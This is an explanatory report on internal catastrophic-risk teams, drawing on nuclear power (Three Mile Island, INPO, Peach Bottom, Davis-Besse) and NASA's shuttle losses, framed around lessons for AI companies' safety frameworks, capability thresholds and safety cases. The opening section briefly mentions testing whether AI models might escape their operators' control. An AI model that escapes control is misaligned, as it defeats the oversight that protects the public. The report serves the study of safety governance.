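# Internal catastrophic-risk teams: precedents in technology companies and other high-risk industries, and what they achieved

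## What an internal risk team does and how its influence can be judged

An internal risk function is a team, officer or committee whose job is to find and limit severe risks that its own organisation's work creates. Banks, airlines, aircraft makers, nuclear operators and NASA have run such functions, some for decades, and several technology companies followed. Companies that build the most advanced AI systems now have them too. Their staff test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, and whether it might escape its operators' control. How much a team can change depends on what the company lets it do, and outsiders have trouble telling whether it changes decisions or only documents them.

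David Robinson raised the comparison with older industries in autumn 2026, as he left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He had overseen the safety reports for twelve of the company's model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reported that he had also led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for measuring severe risks from its models and deciding what each level of risk requires. His essay for The Atlantic explains why he resigned and faults the company's culture.

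Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* reported that Robinson wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, he had met no colleague in his years at OpenAI with professional experience in keeping aircraft safe, running nuclear reactors or preventing financial collapses. This is one employee's recollection, not a count of staff. He also thought the need for such experience was fairly new, since the systems of even six months earlier were much less capable. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reported that one of the changes he called urgent was for AI companies to rely more on the safety expertise of other fields. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the line "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" from his essay.

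In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson describes an airport mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. The flight stays safe because other checks catch the mistake. An internal risk team should provide a similar check on managers' decisions.

### Four powers, and what they depend on

Suppose a company wants to sell a home battery, and its risk team thinks the battery could catch fire. If the team can only advise, it writes a memo to the product manager, who may read it and launch anyway. If it can require a review, the manager must wait until the team has examined the design, but can still launch whatever the review finds. If it can escalate, it can take the disagreement past the manager, and if necessary past the chief executive, to the board of directors. Stop authority is the formal power to halt a launch, a release,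 an operation or, at an AI company, a training run (the long computation that produces a model).

A company has reason to hesitate before giving a risk team stop authority, because a team that isn't responsible for sales has little reason to consider the harm from a delay. Managers with sales targets have the opposite bias, since they have little reason to consider the risk of a fire. Some companies will prefer to leave the decision with a chief executive who is responsible for both. The team's influence then depends in large part on whether the chief executive must hear from it before deciding and must give written reasons for going against its advice.

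Published policies often leave these points open. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from established risk management. Most of the policies use wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development, and the researchers could not tell who had the final say or a veto. They scored only the documents, so a company with a vague policy would score badly even if its practices were firm.

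Formal power also has little effect without three other things. The first is the right reporting line, meaning the person or body the team answers to. If the battery company's risk team answers to the head of product, that executive can soften a warning before anyone more senior reads it, and probably decides the team's pay and promotions. A conscientious board does not solve this by itself. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and that executives may tell them what they seem to want to hear. Large companies commonly respond by setting up two separate channels. The chief risk officer, the senior executive responsible for overall risk management, reports how much risk the company is taking, and the head of internal audit tells the board how reliable that report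 is.

A team needs enough budget to find the problems that would justify using its powers. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write that checks on an AI model's behaviour need scarce specialists and dedicated test equipment, and that the company has to repeat them as people discover new ways around the safeguards. They cite a 2024 estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days. If an evaluation takes six weeks and the team has staff for only one at a time, it could finish two in 110 days. If the company has five models or major updates waiting, either three are released unexamined or the team evaluates all five less thoroughly.

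Access to information also matters. Gomez and colleagues sort what a reviewer might see into structural material (policies, organisation charts), procedural material (internal reports, the design of controls), operational material (staff interviews, incident records) and technical material (logs, code, test results). A reviewer who sees only the policies can confirm that a procedure exists, but needs incident records and interviews to find out whether anyone follows it, and usually needs the technical material to find out whether it works. However, each additional person who can see a company's most sensitive systems is another route by which secrets can leak.

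### The three lines of defence

Many companies divide this work using the "three lines of defence" model. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, traces the model to the late 1990s or early 2000s and describes its origins as opaque. The first line is the people who make and sell the product, who are responsible for its risks. The second is a separate risk function that helps the first line but also monitors and challenges it. The third is internal audit, which is independent of management, checks the other two lines and reports to the board.

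The home battery might pass through the lines like this. Its engineers run heat tests, find that the cells swell when hot, and add a switch that cuts the charge. The product manager signs off. The risk team reads the test results, notices that nobody tested above 35°C, although a closed garage in summer can reach 45°C, and asks for new tests. The manager objects that the shops expect stock in May. The chief risk officer takes the dispute to the chief executive, who postpones the launch until July. The following winter, internal audit picks ten past launches and checks whether the risk team reviewed each one and whether the product teams did what the reviews required. It finds that two products shipped before the required tests had finished and reports this to the board, which asks the chief executive to explain.

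Each line can miss different problems. The engineers know the battery best but also most want it to ship. The risk team has less at stake in meeting the May date but knows less about the cells. The auditors may know very little about cells, but they can tell whether the company follows its own rules.

The model is widespread. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, cited by Schuett, 75% of those who had heard of the model said their organisation followed it. Critics have raised objections for years. Bank researchers complained in 2015 that risk teams are too close to the people pursuing profit and often lack the expertise to contradict them. Another objection is that several layers of checking give everyone a reason to assume that somebody else has looked. A risk team may also fail to realise that it sees only what the product side has chosen to show it. In the battery example,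 the risk team needed to see the temperature range of the tests. If the engineers had sent a one-page summary saying "heat tests passed", the risk team would have approved the launch in good faith.

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. Some companies that used it had scandals, but this is only weak evidence against it because they may have applied it badly. Its popularity is also weak evidence in its favour, since companies may keep it out of habit. Schuett nonetheless recommends parts of it to AI companies, as do Gomez and colleagues.

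### Capability thresholds and safety cases

Reviewers at an AI company have to plan for abilities that no model has yet shown, whereas reviewers at a battery company already know what a fire is and roughly what causes one. Two methods help AI reviewers do this planning.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which an AI company commits to added safeguards or a halt. For instance, if tests show that a model can give a beginner real help in making a dangerous pathogen, the company must have filters and security of a stated strength in place before it continues. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that cannot reach that strength should commit to pausing development or deployment until it can. Thresholds appeal to risk teams because the company agrees to them when no launch date is pressing. Someone who objects later can then point to an agreed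 rule rather than only to a worry.

That advantage disappears if the rule is vague, because people will still have to argue during launch week about what it means. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues describe three usual lines of argument in safety cases for advanced AI. A developer may argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt the harmful act. Each argument needs different evidence. If testers try hard enough to make the model design a pathogen and fail, the result supports the argument that it lacks the ability,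 but provides little evidence about whether the safeguards would hold in a more capable successor.

Requiring a safety case also shifts the burden of proof to the developers, who have to show that the product is safe, instead of leaving the risk team to show that it is dangerous. Reviewers then look for gaps in the developers' argument. But the people who write a safety case usually want to launch the product, so its value still depends on a reviewer who has the time, data and independence to reject it.

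### Four outcomes

A risk team's involvement in a decision can end in four ways.

| Outcome | What it would look like for the battery |
|---|---|
| Work stopped or delayed | The launch moves from May to July while engineers test at 45°C |
| Product altered | The battery ships in May with a lower charging limit |
| Paperwork added only | The battery ships unchanged, with a risk assessment on file |
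| Team overruled or not consulted | The chief executive rejects the objection, or the risk team learns of the launch from the press release |

A delay or an alteration counts as a changed decision only if the record shows what would have happened without the risk team. The July launch might have been caused more by a late supplier than by the team, and the engineers might already have planned the lower charging limit. The best evidence is a document from before the team intervened, such as a signed plan to launch in May, together with one that gives the team's objection as the reason for the change.

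Paperwork lets a later investigator see who knew what, and a manager who must sign a statement of risk may think twice. It is also the easiest result for a company to produce. Schuett notes that because a pause would cost an AI developer so much, the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that their safeguards are adequate, and may comply only superficially.

How often a team is overruled is an ambiguous measure of its influence. A team that is overruled has at least raised an objection, which a captive team would not do. A team with no record of being overruled may have persuaded everyone, or it may have learned to stop objecting. Some influence fits none of the four outcomes, because engineers who expect a hard review often fix problems beforehand.

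### Three grades of evidence

The most basic difficulty is that when a risk team succeeds, no accident happens. If the July battery never catches fire, nobody can say for certain that the May battery would have. The public record is also skewed towards successes and disasters, with little in between. Companies choose which interventions to describe and have an incentive to pick flattering ones, while detailed documents tend to come out after disasters, when investigators and courts can demand them. Finally, careful organisations may both create strong risk teams and take fewer risks, so their good results might have come about without the team.

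The most common grade of evidence is a record of a single decision, such as minutes, emails or testimony showing that a team objected and what the company then did. A well-documented case can settle whether the team influenced the decision, but not how typical that was, and it seldom proves that harm would have followed without the team's objection.

Comparisons between organisations offer broader evidence, but they can't easily separate the effect of risk practices from the effect of being a careful company. Schuett cites a study of Denmark's 500 largest companies, in which those that followed first-line and second-line practices more closely also did better financially. The practices may have helped, or well-run companies may do both. Comparing units within a single company removes some of this doubt. A survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinationals in Germany did this and found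 that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. However, managers may well feel safer simply because they have just been through an audit, even if the actual risk has not fallen.

Catastrophes are also rare, which leaves comparisons with few events to analyze. If twenty companies each had a 1% chance of a catastrophe per year, the chance that none of them had one in ten years would be about 13%. If excellent risk teams halved the yearly risk, that chance would rise only to about 37%. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that the teams worked. Researchers often study more common events instead, such as near misses or ordinary losses, but these may have different causes.

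Researchers can hardly ever run controlled trials on how companies are structured, and the closest substitute is a natural experiment. In a natural experiment, an outside event changes the risk function in some organisations but not in similar ones, for reasons unrelated to how careful they were. Suppose a law required battery makers with more than 500 employees to give a risk officer stop authority. Researchers could compare companies just above and just below that threshold, before and after the law. If fires fell only in the companies above it, the companies' own caution would be an unlikely explanation. The result would still be an average across companies, and if the same law also sent in government inspectors, researchers could not easily separate the inspectors' effect from the risk officers'.

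## Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and over the next few hours much of the reactor's core overheated. Almost all the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owners could repair the reactor, which they never did. Engineers at Babcock and Wilcox, the company that made the reactor, had foreseen the mistake the operators made during the accident and had asked in writing for instructions to prevent it.

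### The Babcock and Wilcox memos

A reactor of this type keeps its cooling water under high pressure so that it can't boil. A tank called the pressurizer regulates the pressure, and the relief valve on top of it opens when the pressure gets too high. If the valve then fails to close, water escapes, the pressure falls and emergency pumps start automatically. The falling pressure also lets water in the reactor boil, and the steam pushes water up into the pressurizer. The gauge there then shows a rising level even though the reactor is losing water. The operators at Three Mile Island had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

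Operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same maker, had done much the same thing in September 1977. Their reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so nothing serious followed. Babcock and Wilcox and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both investigated, but neither told other utilities what the operators should have done.

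In November 1977, Joseph Kelly, a Babcock and Wilcox engineer, wrote to several managers proposing guidance for customers on when operators could safely stop the emergency pumps. A colleague in customer service replied that the Davis-Besse operators had responded correctly, given their training. Bert Dunn, who ran the company's analysis of emergency cooling, sent a stronger memo in February 1978. He wrote that if the Davis-Besse reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. Dunn revised his proposed instructions after talking to customer service and believed the matter was settled.

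The instructions were not sent because customer service, which controlled what went out to the utilities, still doubted that they were technically sound. If operators left the pumps on, the whole system might fill with water and force it out through the relief valves. Donald Hallman, a manager in customer service, held the instructions back, and in August 1978 he asked another manager, Bruce Karrasch, to have his engineers resolve the question. Karrasch's unit had sent no written answer by the time of the accident, almost eight months later. The President's Commission used the phrase "fell between the cracks" to describe what happened to the warning.

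Nobody rejected the warning. Hallman's doubt was reasonable, and answering it was ordinary engineering work. But Kelly and Dunn could only advise, and no rule required anyone to answer them by a set date or to refer an unanswered safety question to someone more senior. The President's Commission later recommended that suppliers and utilities set deadlines for resolving such questions and impose sanctions for missing them.

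Others had noticed the same danger. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this error, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, sent Babcock and Wilcox a similar analysis that April. The company took nine months to reply to the engineer and never told its customers about the danger. It also hadn't told them that relief valves had already stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors.

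The President's Commission thought that Dunn's warning could have prevented the accident if people had heeded it. This depends partly on how staff at Three Mile Island would have handled a bulletin. Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, gave reports from other plants to technical analysts with no nuclear background, who sometimes took months to pass them on. A reviewer in the training department often took several more months. A bulletin sent in February 1978 would probably have reached the operators before the accident, but one sent that autumn might not have.

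Metropolitan Edison's quality assurance programme met the NRC's requirements, but those covered only equipment classified as "safety-related". The relief valve that failed was not classified this way, so the company's inspectors had no duty to check it. The company also had too few inspectors, and the NRC did not require anyone outside line management to assess the safety of the operating procedures.

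### Safety engineers on site

The President's Commission recommended that every nuclear company have a separate safety group reporting to high-level management. The NRC adopted a version of this in NUREG-0737, a set of post-accident requirements, by making each plant seeking a new operating licence create an independent safety engineering group.

The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (1981) required a group to have at least five full-time engineers, each with a degree and two to four years' experience in their field, including one or two in nuclear work. They worked at the plant but reported to a senior technical executive elsewhere, outside the chain of command for power production. They studied events at other plants, watched operations and maintenance, and sent management a summary at least monthly.

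Plants already had two layers of review. A committee of plant staff examined proposed changes, and a separate group at the utility audited them. In *Independent Safety Engineering Group (ISEG)*, Denton (1980), who headed reactor regulation at the NRC, explained to the agency's commissioners why his staff wanted a third layer. Engineers in this new group would judge how well the plant staff performed and whether quality assurance worked, and would look for lessons from reactors of similar design. Denton argued that they had to be on site because they needed daily contact with operators and constant access to records.

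He deliberately gave the engineers no power to sign off on anything, because signing off would draw them into the operating organisation they were supposed to judge. A specification for the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, the NRC's *Independent Safety Engineering Group (ISEG)*, gives the group authority to make "detailed recommendations". So these teams had good access and a reporting line that a plant manager could not easily control, but they had no stop authority. That also makes their influence hard to trace. When a plant manager accepted a suggestion, the file might show little more than a revised procedure.

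Denton had described the criteria as tentative, to be refined at new plants before the NRC applied them to all plants. The NRC also considered broader management requirements for every plant. According to its *Task I.B*, NRC consultants estimated that better management and staffing could cut human errors by 20% at the worst-run quarter of plants, by 10% at the middle half, and not at all at the best-run quarter. They put the total cost at about $66 million. These estimates were expert judgement and had not been tested in a trial, but the NRC thought the benefit large enough to give the issue medium priority. It closed the work in January 1987 without new requirements, citing the industry's own initiatives, and twelve weeks later ordered the Peach Bottom plant to shut down.

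Owners of plants that had the groups later asked for more freedom. Seabrook's owner asked to drop the five-person minimum, according to an NRC record of the request. In an application also in the NRC library, the South Texas plant's owner asked to take the group out of the technical specifications attached to the plant's licences and describe it instead in the safety analysis report, which an owner can usually change with less regulatory involvement. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, later sought similar freedom for the older off-site review committees. NEI's *Streamlined Use of Off-Site Review Committee* proposes removing the formal licensing requirement and then scaling the committees to what the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations expects.

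### How INPO works

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the accident, and they fund it. They acted partly to protect themselves, since a second accident at any plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. INPO has no legal power to shut a reactor and relies instead on inspections, embarrassment and financial pressure. Some people now propose it as a model for AI companies.

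An inspection team includes engineers and operators on loan from other utilities. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with INPO's written objectives, and presents its findings to the utility's top executives at an exit meeting. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. If the grade is poor, INPO makes extra progress visits and may schedule the plant's next evaluation earlier.

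The grade matters because other chief executives see it. Rees describes annual meetings at which INPO's president showed the assembled heads of the utilities the latest grades on a screen. An executive can dismiss a consultant's report more easily than a poor grade seen by peers whose businesses the plant endangers.

Insurance adds a financial incentive. Utilities buy much of their cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer they own. By 1984 NEIL required Philadelphia Electric, as a condition of insurance, to have INPO send NEIL every evaluation report on the company's nuclear units. NEIL also came to consider INPO's grades when setting premiums.

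INPO keeps its reports and grades confidential. Utilities are probably more candid as a result, and operators on loan can criticise a plant without their comments ending up in a lawsuit or a newspaper. The drawback is that the public cannot see a bad grade, and a chief executive who ignores one faces pressure only from other people in the industry.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors. In January 1988, Zack Pate, INPO's president, described INPO's dealings with the company in a confidential letter to a committee of its board. Austin, the utility's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC, which made it part of the public record (Austin, 1988).

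INPO's evaluators had found declining performance in December 1984. They told the chief executive that managers and supervisors would not confront poor work, and that plant managers expected their superiors to overturn any strict action they took. A year later INPO put the plant in its lowest category, 5. The executives were so defensive at the exit meeting that Pate sent the chief executive a special letter about it. INPO made a progress visit in April 1986, evaluated the plant again that October, and raised it to category 4. The NRC was also complaining, and its chairman met privately with the chief executive in November 1986.

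On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant shut because operators had been sleeping on shift. In interviews the company later conducted, one person recalled an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Others described video games on the control room computers and rubber-band fights.

The information that led to the shutdown came from six engineers from General Electric, whom Philadelphia Electric had hired in late 1986 and assigned to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The company gave them no authority over the shift. The operators kept at least one of them away from the controls, and on another occasion a crew laughed as they threw a quality assurance inspector out of the control room. The engineers told management what they saw, and when management did not act, they went to the NRC. The reactors stopped because the engineers could report the problem outside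 the company, and because the NRC could order a shutdown.

INPO had diagnosed the underlying problem more than two years earlier, but it had given its warnings to the executives whose management it was criticising. In Pate's chronology, INPO first briefed directors on 28 August 1987, five months after the shutdown, at the directors' request.

From then on, INPO's pressure was much harder to ignore. In August, Philadelphia Electric had submitted a recovery plan that dealt mainly with the plant and its operators. Pate told the board's committee that the plan might well win the NRC's approval, but that the changes would not last because nothing fundamental had changed at headquarters. In September the NRC's commissioners also rejected the company's account. A spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) called the chairman's rebuke the strongest he had heard him give. The company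 announced a reorganisation in October. When INPO's team returned later that month with another long list of problems, the chief executive asked, in effect, whether they realised the company had just reorganised.

Pate replied in a January letter that the same managers held the key positions in the new structure. Operators, supervisors and the plant manager had lost their jobs, he wrote, but nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He called the conduct at the plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and asked for copies of the letter to go to every director, the plant's co-owners, the NRC's leaders and NEIL. In a covering note of 29 January, Austin told the NRC that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". Austin resigned five days later, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

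The timing suggests that INPO's letter hastened the change in senior management, and the October reorganisation suggests that the company would have preferred to give existing managers new posts. However, the company had already begun looking outside for a senior officer to lead its nuclear work when Austin forwarded the letter. The NRC was also keeping two reactors idle, and state officials were fighting over who should pay for replacement power, as an agenda paper of the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) records. INPO had consistently pressed its point about headquarters since 1984, but the board listened only after a shutdown. The case is therefore better evidence that INPO can influence who runs a troubled utility than that it can keep a utility out of trouble.

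Pate also disliked much of what the company proposed to add after the shutdown. The plans included quality inspectors on every shift, a management assistance staff, a larger role for quality assurance and outside advisers to the board. He thought some of these were necessary but the total was excessive, because staff would conclude that top management did not trust its line managers, and those managers would feel less responsible. He even thought the operators had probably behaved worse because they resented the General Electric engineers. He had a point, since more inspectors would not reform a crew that threw out the ones it had. But the engineers he described as irritants also got the truth to the regulator, after INPO's own visits had failed to change the crews' conduct.

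### The corroded reactor head

Davis-Besse, the plant involved in the 1977 warning, had another serious failure in March 2002. During a shutdown for refuelling and inspection, its owner, FirstEnergy, found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to control the reaction, had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining held back the pressure. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, calls the corrosion the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

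*Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the NRC task force's findings, lists several clues available to the plant's staff: filters clogged with boric acid and corrosion particles, deposits on the fins of the air coolers, and large deposits on the vessel head. According to GAO, staff also showed the NRC's resident inspector rust and boric acid on the head during the 2000 refuelling outage. The NRC later let the plant postpone an inspection for cracks.

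The task force concluded that the damage was preventable. The reasons given in *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* include the owner's failure to ensure that safety issues at the plant got appropriate attention, and the failure of the owner, the NRC and the wider industry to follow up experience from other plants. Learning from other plants was one of the main jobs for which the NRC had designed the safety engineering groups, and the utilities had founded INPO, after Three Mile Island.

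FirstEnergy said its staff knew that the nozzles in the reactor head would eventually crack, but expected to see the problem at other plants first because Davis-Besse was fairly new, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The NRC answered that the company had gone further and behaved as if cracking there "can't happen". An internal reviewer who shared this belief would have seen the rust but taken it for old leakage from somewhere harmless. FirstEnergy's own 2002 analysis of its management blamed a focus on production and a habit of doing the minimum that the regulator required.

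The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, then its largest fine ever, and the company paid another $28 million in a settlement with the Justice Department. The reactor restarted in 2004, and the NRC continued extra inspections through 2009. INPO had inspected Davis-Besse, as it did every American plant, throughout the years when acid was corroding the reactor vessel head, but neither INPO nor anyone else recognised the danger in time. At Peach Bottom, INPO had seen the danger but could not get the company to act.

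### What the shutdown statistics show

The industry's record improved a great deal between the two Davis-Besse events and afterwards. A common measure is unplanned automatic shutdowns, in which the protection system stops the reactor because a reading is out of bounds. James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical American plant had about seven of these a year in the early 1980s and typically none by 2010. Over the same period, plants' output rose from about 63% of the maximum possible to about 91%. Most of the fall in shutdowns came in the 1980s, when INPO was new and most active.

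Rees gives INPO much of the credit. Drawing largely on documents and people in the industry, he explains convincingly how peer pressure worked on executives who had previously run their plants in isolation. He also thinks INPO needed the NRC behind it, since utilities cooperated with their own institute partly to avoid harsher treatment from the government. On this account, the improvement can't be neatly divided between INPO and the regulator, because each made the other more effective.

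A harder problem is the lack of a comparison group, since every American nuclear utility joined INPO. The years after 1979 also brought new NRC requirements, redesigned control rooms and far more practice on simulators. Better training is only partly a rival explanation, because INPO ran the programme that accredited utilities' training. Plant owners also had financial reasons to avoid shutdowns, since each one meant buying replacement power and state regulators were increasingly willing to make shareholders pay for it. Japan's reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns than American ones in the 1980s without an equivalent of INPO, so it is possible to achieve low shutdown rates by other means.

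Ownership is the one factor for which a useful comparison exists. From the late 1990s, as several states opened their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared reactors before and after their sale with reactors that were not sold. Safety at the sold reactors did not get worse, despite fears that the new owners would neglect it. On some measures it improved, and the reactors also generated more electricity. INPO and the NRC oversaw both groups, so oversight alone cannot explain the difference. The sales came too late to explain the improvement of the 1980s, but Hausman's result suggests that some of the later gains came about because owners earned more when their plants ran reliably.

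INPO probably contributed substantially to the fall in shutdowns, but nobody can put a percentage on its contribution. Its confidentiality makes the effect harder to estimate, since outside researchers cannot easily check whether plants with poor grades improved faster than similar plants with better ones.

Shutdown counts are also a limited guide to catastrophic risk. Many shutdowns start with equipment faults or human errors that can begin an accident, but some dangers do not disturb a running reactor. According to the NRC, the cavity at Davis-Besse caused no actual problems while the reactor was operating, so the acid could corrode the steel for years without adding a shutdown to the plant's record.

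## NASA's safety organisation from Challenger to Starliner

NASA has lost two space shuttles, Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, each with a crew of seven. Both times, outside investigators blamed the way the agency organised its safety work as well as the hardware, and NASA reorganised. The published record is unusually full, so we can trace over almost forty years how NASA handled cases where engineers were worried but had incomplete data, and managers had a deadline to meet.

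### The night before Challenger

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. Forecasters expected a freezing night before the launch on 28 January 1986, and Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal. In a teleconference on the evening of 27 January, Thiokol advised NASA not to launch with the seals colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

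The engineers had suggestive evidence but no proof. Gas had leaked past the seals most seriously on the coldest launch, but it had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. Managers at Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, attacked the reasoning, and Thiokol asked for a break to confer in private. Its engineers repeated their objections. A senior executive then told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers, without polling the engineers, agreed to recommend the launch. The vice-president later testified that NASA had reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring Thiokol to show the boosters would fail. A joint leaked the next morning, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off.

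Nobody thought to invite a safety officer to the teleconference before Challenger's launch, and the team that managed the countdown had no safety representative either. In its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), the Rogers Commission says it was surprised to realise, after many hours of testimony, that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle hardware.

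A working safety office could have found a warning in the O-ring records. Inspectors saw one damaged or leaking O-ring in this type of joint in the first nine shuttle flights, then saw such problems on more than half of the flights from the tenth onwards. Nobody plotted the trend, although Marshall's head of quality told the Rogers Commission that the data, properly assembled, "just jumps off the page at you". Safety staff had also weakened the reporting system themselves. In 1983 the safety director at Johnson Space Center in Houston proposed cutting reporting requirements, and the managers of the whole shuttle programme then stopped receiving reports of Marshall's safety problems.

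### Vaughan's explanation

After years studying the same records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*) that the managers were mostly following the rules. When engineers first found a damaged seal, they analysed it, judged that the joint had enough margin, and recorded the risk as acceptable. They then compared the next, slightly worse, damage with what they had already accepted. Each step was reasonable and documented, but over several years, damage that the designers had never intended to allow became a normal finding. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

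On this account, the engineers lost the argument in January 1986 partly because they were asking colleagues to reject a risk they had all accepted before, with evidence that fell short of the standard they normally demanded of each other. More safety officers might not have helped, since they would have learned the same idea of what was normal.

Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than managers' recklessness does, but some people did break rules. After severe seal damage on a 1985 flight, Marshall placed a launch constraint on the next six flights, which was a formal notice that a problem was serious enough to justify not launching. Marshall's booster manager waived it each time, and Marshall broke the rules by not telling the programme's managers in Houston about it. An independent office could also have noticed the trend by counting damaged seals, without questioning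 anyone's culture. NASA needed both someone outside the boosters' chain of command and someone willing to re-examine a risk that everyone else considered settled.

### Columbia

NASA strengthened its safety offices after 1986, and safety staff attended the management meetings during Columbia's last flight but said very little. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the shuttle's fuel tank during the climb and hit the left wing at about 775 feet per second. Foam had come off on many earlier flights and the shuttles had landed safely, so managers had come to regard foam loss as a matter of repairs between flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) drew heavily on Vaughan's work to explain how this happened.

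Engineers could not tell from the launch film how badly the foam had damaged the wing, so they wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph it. The Board's text, as published by Spaceflight Now, lists three requests for images and at least eight other missed chances to discover the damage. The head of the mission management team stopped one effort to get pictures after asking who needed them and finding no formal requirement. The engineers had sent their request through their own department instead of the shuttle programme. According to Furniss, the Board's chairman told Congress that NASA's bureaucracy had also prevented it from accepting a government mapping agency's offer of images.

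NASA told a Senate hearing that the images were available for anything urgent, but that it "had no basis upon which to determine urgency", according to SpaceRef's transcript. The engineers wanted the images to find out whether the matter was urgent. Like Thiokol's engineers in 1986, they had to show that the shuttle was unsafe before managers would act. Hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry on 1 February and destroyed the shuttle. Images might not have saved the crew, although NASA later studied a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis for the Board and thought it might have been feasible.

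The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held that safety staff who stayed silent could not provide the checks and balances they were there for. Silence was likely because the shuttle programme paid for most of their work, and because they lacked the engineers to run a detailed analysis of their own and so depended on the programme for facts.

The Board therefore proposed an independent technical authority. Shuttles often flew with parts that did not meet a written requirement, and each exception needed a waiver, which the programme manager could approve while also having to meet the schedule and budget. The Board wanted to give control of the requirements and all waivers to engineers funded independently of the programme. It also wanted headquarters to have direct authority over safety staff at every level.

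NASA first tried a separate authority, then adopted a looser arrangement in which senior engineers, safety officers and doctors at its centres act as "technical authorities" alongside each programme. They can refuse to agree that a risk is acceptable and take the dispute to more senior officials, but the programme manager still runs the programme. In February 2017 a team started examining whether this arrangement met the Board's intent, according to minutes from NASA (2018).

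### The NASA Engineering and Safety Center

NASA announced a second new body in 2003, while the Board was still at work: the NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC), a pool of specialists who test and analyse other people's technical problems. In SpaceRef's *NASA Announces Independent Engineering and Safety Center*, NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, promised that the centre would be able to have "direct operational influence on any agency mission".

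The Office of the Chief Engineer at headquarters funds the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, so a programme manager who dislikes a finding cannot cut the centre's budget. In May 2004 the centre had about 60 full-time staff, up to 200 part-time experts and a budget of $45 million, according to Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004). Anyone can ask it for help. About a quarter of its first 49 requests came from the agency itself, and the rest came from individual engineers, safety experts, senior managers and at least two anonymous people.

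The NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC) has a review board of about 35 members that meets weekly and votes on major decisions. According to *Frequently Asked Questions About the NESC*, the board seeks consensus, and when it cannot reach one, it responds to the minority views and records them. NASA has a separate procedure for the whole workforce. Under the *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, a person who disagrees with a decision can have the objection formally documented and resolved, and it can go up to the agency's leaders. An engineer quoted by NASA says that the chief engineer and the head of safety ask for dissenting opinions at the safety review before every launch.

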